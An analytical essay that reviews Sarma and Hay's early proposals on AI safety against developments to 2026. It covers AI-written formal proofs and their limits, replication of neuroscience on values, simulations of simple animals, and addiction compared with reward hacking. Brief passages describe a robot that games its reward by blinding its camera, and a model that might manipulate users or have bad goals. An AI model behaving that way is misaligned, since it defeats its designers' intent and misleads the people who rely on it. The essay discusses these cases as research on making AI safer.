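Sarma and Hay doubted that the language-based question-answering systems of 2017, such as Watson, would last as components of advanced AI. They expected computer algebra and theorem proving to benefit from machine learning without being absorbed by it. Watson's design did not become the basis of advanced AI, as they expected, but another language-based design did. Systems built on it now do the mathematics that Sarma and Hay expected specialised software to do.

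In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that a month earlier OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had written its results in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

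These systems can also start from ordinary language. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from the company Axiom that translates a problem from words into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate checker then verifies. The language model proposes steps, as Mathematica did in Lewis's bridge, and the proof can be checked without assuming those steps are correct.

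Sarma and Hay were therefore right that theorem provers would remain distinct, and provers matter more now than they did in 2017. Their forecast for computer algebra is harder to judge. A CAS can still do a long calculation quickly, but a language model can now supply many of the suggestions that a prover might once have needed from a CAS. Their recommendation to check proofs independently has held up better than their hope of making the component itself robust. Nobody has made language models logically sound, but they don't need to be if their proofs are checked.

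The proof checker still has to be correct. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) emphasises that Lean relies on a small trusted core and that other programs can check its proofs independently. These independent checks are useful because the core has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. Checking can also require a powerful computer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own machine, and Anthropic had to give him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

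A more common problem is that the computer proves the wrong statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume so.

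igorrivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, measured the problem in a test of Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 textbook problems in analysis. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements meant what the textbook meant. Checking the statement can itself be a large job. Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure that it proves the right theorem, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI's new ability to prove theorems but warn that a hasty effort to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

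### From verified libraries to whole AI systems

Software verification has also become much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. The researchers began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. They turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash.

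The proofs fill about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and while writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. They use Rocq, formerly called Coq, one of the provers that Sarma and Hay recommended connecting to a computer algebra system.

The best argument for extending such guarantees to AI systems is that we no longer have to trust a proof's author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while searching for a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues similarly about security that if AI can automate proofs, defenders may no longer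 have to race to patch one flaw after another. Galois is a verification company and stands to gain from this, but the 123 libraries are good evidence that the cost has fallen.

This could make AI systems safer even if nobody understands a model's goals. Engineers could run a model inside a program that controls which files it can change, then try to prove that the program never alters a file outside one folder, whatever text the model produces. The proof would hold whether the model's goals were good or bad, which no test of the model's behaviour can guarantee. It would also fit Sarma and Hay's original argument, because a sound component would leave the model one less weakness to exploit.

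However, a guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the library proofs, which cover 239 specified points of entry and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A library could satisfy all these proofs and still return wrong answers, as the sorting function that always returns an empty list would. Claude did prove a stronger property of one program, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard. This was possible because the standard already specified precisely what the program should do.

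Program size is another obstacle. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as a lower-risk place to start, and other defences that can cover larger programs. AI-written proofs may raise this limit quickly, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests.

Making proofs easier to produce does much less to solve the problem of specification. A proof can show that the software running a language model does the model's arithmetic correctly, but the model could still manipulate its users. To rule out manipulation, engineers would need a formal definition that distinguishes it from honest persuasion in every conversation the model might have. They could state precisely that an AI agent must never spend more than £100 without approval, and perhaps prove that the payment software enforces the limit,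 but nobody has a comparable definition of treating a customer fairly.

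## Replicating the science of values and simulating simple animals, 2017 to 2026

A prior drawn from neuroscience can be no more reliable than the studies behind it. In March 2017, before he applied this concern to AI, Sarma wrote *Doing Things Twice (Or Differently)*, a short paper on which published findings scientists should check when they cannot check them all. Sarma (2017) recommends starting with linchpin results, the findings on which much other research depends.

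His example comes from medicine, where poor or fraudulent studies have sometimes shaped treatment guidelines. He cites a review of beta-blockers, which doctors gave to surgical patients to protect the heart. After the reviewers excluded the discredited trials, the remaining trials suggested that starting the drugs before surgery raised the risk of death.

Which finding is best to check depends on how many projects rely on it as well as how doubtful it is. Suppose one finding has a 50% chance of being true and supports two projects, while another has a 90% chance and supports forty. If a false finding wastes every project built on it, the first wastes 0.5 × 2 = 1 project on average and the second wastes 0.1 × 40 = 4. Checking the second would be better, even though it is more likely to be true.

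Sarma prefers to speak of validating a result, because repeating an experiment is only one way to check it. A theoretical result may need closer scrutiny, and a badly designed experiment may produce the same wrong result every time. For example, an electrode in one brain region also stimulates nerve fibres that just pass through it. A second laboratory with the same equipment would get the same result, but one that used light to activate only the region's own cells might not.

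Sarma reviews several ways to find linchpins. Scientists can organize replications themselves, as the psychologist Jonathan Schooler and several colleagues did when they agreed to replicate each other's results before publication. Funders could poll researchers, though some might nominate a rival's work to attack it. Funders could also ask applicants to list the earlier results their proposed project relies on. Sarma prefers text mining, in which software would search citation networks and the wording of papers to reduce tens of thousands of candidates to perhaps a hundred, from which experts would choose.

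Text mining would require few resources once the papers were freely available, but it is hard to tell from a citation network whether later work depends on a finding or people cite it out of habit. Applicants probably know better which result, if wrong, would make their project fail. Researchers are still discussing how to choose which findings to replicate. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) examines the values that scientists might consider when they make this choice with limited money and time.

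### The replication proposal and its outcome

In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma and colleagues applied this thinking to the neuropsychology of human values. Anyone could nominate an important study on a wiki-style site. Knowledgeable researchers would then debate the nominations, possibly by the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed. In this method, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over several rounds. The answers are anonymous, so a famous professor has less influence than in a meeting. Laboratories would replicate the studies the experts selected.

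The proposal's wide range of candidates includes contemplative neuroscience, which compares experienced meditators' reports about their minds with researchers' observations of their brains. Another candidate is a theory that human infants, who depend on their carers for years, form a sense of self partly by learning to predict other minds. Sarma and colleagues recognise that many claims in these fields are too vague to replicate, so they also want to identify "linchpin" controversies that experts could work through in workshops or special issues of journals.

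In November 2018, Sarma and colleagues called this effort the most immediate next step and announced a project on the Open Science Framework, a website where scientists share plans and data. They were collecting suggestions for studies to check. There is no sign that the project published a replication.

They had been optimistic about the cost, writing that the Center for Open Science had shown that large replication efforts were achievable with modest resources. The best-known of these efforts repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

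The newest large project covers six disciplines. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when they weighted each paper equally. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Saunders reports a replication rate of 49% for psychology in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*.

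The two projects selected different papers in different ways, so the difference between 36% and 49% does not show that psychology has become more reliable. The rate also depends on the definition of success, and Tyner and colleagues got rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen definitions they tried. The phrase "modest resources" now looks optimistic, because their paper has more than two hundred authors and the teams completed replications for only 164 of the 198 papers they started on.

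Neither rate is much evidence about the seven emotional systems, because both projects studied research on people, whereas Panksepp relied heavily on experiments in which scientists stimulated or damaged animals' brains. A comparable project on those experiments would have been closer to what Sarma and colleagues needed.

### Whether basic emotions are inherited

One of the controversies they name bears directly on their proposal. Panksepp and the neurologist Antonio Damasio trace the basic emotions to programs that evolution has preserved. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people mostly construct emotions from bodily sensations and learned concepts, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux partly agrees.

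Panksepp's best evidence comes from brain stimulation. A weak current at certain sites beneath the cortex makes a cat or a rat attack, flee or explore, and similar sites have similar effects in different species. Animals also work to turn some of these currents on and others off, which Panksepp took as a sign that the stimulation feels good or bad. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play with each other, so the basic urge to play does not seem to require the cortex.

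Barrett accepts that such circuits control behaviour, but doubts that each one corresponds to an emotion, because a frightened rat may freeze, flee or attack, depending on the circumstances. Studies also show that people often scowl when they are not angry and often don't when they are, and researchers have not found a pattern of heart rate, breathing or brain activity that reliably identifies each emotion. The human findings are weaker evidence against Panksepp than they may seem, since brain scanners show small, deep structures poorly and people can partly control their faces. But Sarma and colleagues report that Barrett also questions the older animal studies, suggesting that their methods may be unreliable and that scientists have interpreted them too freely.

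LeDoux distinguishes two things people call fear. In a framework he published with the psychiatrist Daniel Pine in 2016, circuits beneath the cortex detect threats and control defensive reactions, while the conscious feeling of fear depends on the cortex. People can react physically to a threatening picture they do not consciously see, which suggests the reaction does not require the feeling. The framework might also explain why drugs that make rats less timid have often been disappointing as treatments for human anxiety.

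The dispute remains open. The two sides need experiments for which their theories predict different results, which is validation in Sarma's broader sense. Repeating the classic experiments would not settle it, because a rat that attacks under stimulation would presumably attack again, and the two sides would still disagree about whether it was angry.

The outcome matters for a machine that starts with a mammalian prior. If Panksepp is right, the seven systems are reasonable first hypotheses about what people want, and evidence from other mammals bears directly on them. If LeDoux is right, the systems would still predict much behaviour but reveal less about what people want. A flinch might then belong to what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, which turns wants into actions, and a machine would be wrong to treat it as a value.

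If Barrett is right, mammals inherit less in common, perhaps little more than bodily needs and a sense of what is pleasant or unpleasant. The machine would have to learn categories such as anger from people and their writing, not from brain anatomy.

### From worm to fly to zebrafish

The 2018 paper added a second line of research to the work on human values. Sarma and colleagues proposed realistic simulations of simple animals, first the roundworm *C. elegans*, then the fruit fly and the zebrafish. Much of this work was already under way, and they wanted to bring it to the attention of people in AI safety.

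They made three claims. The first was that simple animals do things that are difficult for AI systems, so simulating their nervous systems in virtual environments could give AI researchers new designs to study. They wrote that a fly navigates at least as well as the best self-driving vehicles while using far less power. They also suspected that AI systems needed so many examples because, unlike people, these systems had no body through which to ground their concepts. Language models have since learned to prove difficult theorems without a body, so some kinds of advanced reasoning evidently do not require one.

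Their second claim is that value alignment may benefit from neuropsychology and from comparing the brains of different species. Here they revise their earlier scheme, which divided human values into mammalian values, cognition and culture. The new first layer contains the reward systems that all mammals share (Panksepp's seven, and possibly curiosity and learning skills). The second contains reward systems that humans have elaborated, for instance in storytelling, gift giving and attachment to a group. The third contains what people have produced by thinking about their values over several millennia.

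The middle layer is an improvement because it places human social life between animal emotion and deliberate thought. But it is only a list, and does not explain how a drive shared by all mammals becomes a custom of giving presents. Sarma and colleagues add that parents instil values in children partly by choosing what to expose them to, and that developers might do the same for AI systems. Anthropic later trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs, which is closer to this suggestion than to a model of brain circuits.

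The third claim is that the two lines of research would help each other. This requires some connection between a worm and a mammal. Sarma and colleagues point out that insects and mammals share many of the chemical systems behind motivation, and that all vertebrates have basal ganglia, which help coordinate movement. The connection is most plausible for SEEKING, which depends on dopamine. A simulated worm is unlikely to reveal much about CARE or PLAY.

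Their neuron counts have mostly held up. The table compares them with the counts in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Animal | Sarma and colleagues, 2018 | Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 300 |
| Fruit fly | About 100,000 | 130,000 to 140,000 in the adult brain |
| Zebrafish | About 10 million | About 10 million in the adult, 100,000 in the larva |

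The zebrafish figure is right for adults, but Sarma and colleagues recommended the fish partly because researchers could record activity across the whole brain of a larva. A larva has fewer neurons than an adult fly, so moving from the fly to the larval fish gives researchers a vertebrate brain but not a larger one. For mammals, the 2018 paper gives a range from 100 million neurons in the brown rat to 10 billion in the human neocortex. The upper figure leaves out the rest of the human brain, and some mammals have far more neurons than that. Zanichelli and colleagues put the elephant at 257 billion.

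### What the simulations can do

OpenWorm has a working simulation in which a nervous system drives muscles and a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. The model has 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles, according to the *Modeling Phase Roadmap* (OpenWorm, 2026). Signals pass from the nerves to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot sense anything. It would keep going if something tapped its head, whereas a real worm would reverse. In February 2026 sensory feedback was still a proposal, with a target date of December 2026.

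According to the roadmap, the simulated worm matches real worms to within 15% on measures such as speed and the frequency of the body's waves. This claim is hard to assess because the roadmap also lists the software for automatically comparing simulated and real movement as broken, and says the standard run lasts 15 milliseconds, far less than a crawling worm needs for one full bend. OpenWorm reports other recent developments, including a toolbox for the worm's wiring data and a prototype that uses language models to check worm models, but sensory feedback is not among them.

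Another group has already simulated a worm whose movement changes what it senses next. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this 2024 simulation, BAAIWorm, which uses some of OpenWorm's models. Its virtual worm senses a food gradient and zigzags towards the source. The model includes 136 of the worm's neurons, and its builders checked five of them against electrical recordings. The simulation does not yet include any other behaviours.

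Work on the fly has advanced faster than a reader of the 2018 paper might have expected, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its entire brain. Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate more than 127,000 neurons, though their model does not include a body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the modellers set a single free parameter, the overall strength of the connections, so that stimulating sugar-sensing neurons activated a feeding muscle's motor neuron by about the right amount. The model then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. Zebrafish models are further behind because nobody had finished checking a complete wiring map by 2025. However, one simplified model can hold its position in moving water by sight, and its builders have also run it in a swimming robot.

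Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces an animal's behavior, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. The distinction matters for AI safety because researchers who want to learn how an animal's motives work need a model with the same causes, and realistic movement is weak evidence that a model has them. In 2026, for example, researchers connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination until it walked realistically, although no such animal exists.

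### Addiction as reward hacking

Sarma and colleagues also wanted to run safety tests on simulated animals. AI researchers had already built small virtual environments that test, for example, whether a system lets people interrupt it or causes damage while pursuing its goal. These environments also test for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives the example of a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

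In their 2018 paper, Sarma and colleagues treat addiction as the animal version of this. They ask how susceptibility to addiction varies between species, and whether engineers could add something to a simulated brain to make it less susceptible. A drug can activate an animal's reward system without providing the food or company that the system normally responds to, much as the robot gets its signal without the thing the signal stands for.

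The robot's problem also differs from addiction. The robot may be pursuing its reward well, and the mistake is in the reward its designers chose. Many addicted people want to stop and cannot, so their problem is at least partly in how they act on their wants. Drugs also change the brain over time, whereas the robot's reward can stay the same. A module that cured addiction in a simulated fly might therefore do nothing for the robot.

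Current simulations could not settle the matter anyway. To detect reward hacking, a researcher must measure both the reward an animal registers and how well it is doing, such as whether it is eating enough. The whole-brain fly model takes its connection strengths directly from the wiring map, so the virtual fly cannot learn to want a drug. The model also treats neurons that release dopamine as if they simply excited their neighbours, and leaves out their slower effects on how other neurons work. Zanichelli and colleagues list such chemical signalling among the mechanisms that brain models still mostly omit. Sarma and colleagues most needed this signalling from a simulation, because they expected motivation to connect insects with mammals.

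### Later work on alignment through neuroscience

The most direct successor is *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), which Safron and Hay wrote with other colleagues. It relies on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. Such an agent builds a model of itself and the world, and Safron, Hay and their colleagues argue that it could learn to understand other minds and cooperate with them. Over time it would develop "value cores", fairly stable states that it tends to return to in imagination and action.

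The 2018 paper opened with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but suggested that the designers of a safe system might deliberately couple its intelligence to its goals. The 2022 paper goes further and argues that intelligence and goals are entangled in active inference agents, so a highly intelligent agent would be less likely to have values incompatible with ours. It keeps the idea of modelling AI on mammalian nervous systems, but its case depends on a general theory of how nervous systems make predictions, so its main argument could survive even if the seven emotional systems turned out to be a poor prior.

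*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, shares Sarma's broader aim of using neuroscience to make AI safer. It evaluates approaches such as imitating the brain's architecture and training AI systems on recordings of brain activity. Two of its authors, Niccolò Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov, also worked on the 2025 report on brain emulation. That report cites Sarma's 2018 overview of OpenWorm as a source on how the worm simulation works. It mentions easier alignment as one of several reasons people want to emulate brains, but doesn't test whether emulation would help.

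Kiefer discusses a proposal closely related to the mammalian prior, to work out the brain's basic "cost functions" (which determine what it tries to avoid) and install them in AI systems. He thinks this would provide only half of what is needed, because a living thing's desires arise from restless physical fluctuations in its body, which its cost functions merely constrain. Digital computers suppress such fluctuations so that their programs run exactly, so he concludes that a digital agent would lack motives of its own even if it had the right cost functions. If he is right, a digital worm or fly could never have the motives that Sarma and colleagues hoped to study.

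Kiefer argues that this lack of motivation helps explain why AI systems hack their rewards. Addiction complicates that explanation, because rats that press a lever for cocaine are alive and, by his account, have their own desires, yet they too can pursue a reward at the expense of what it evolved to promote.
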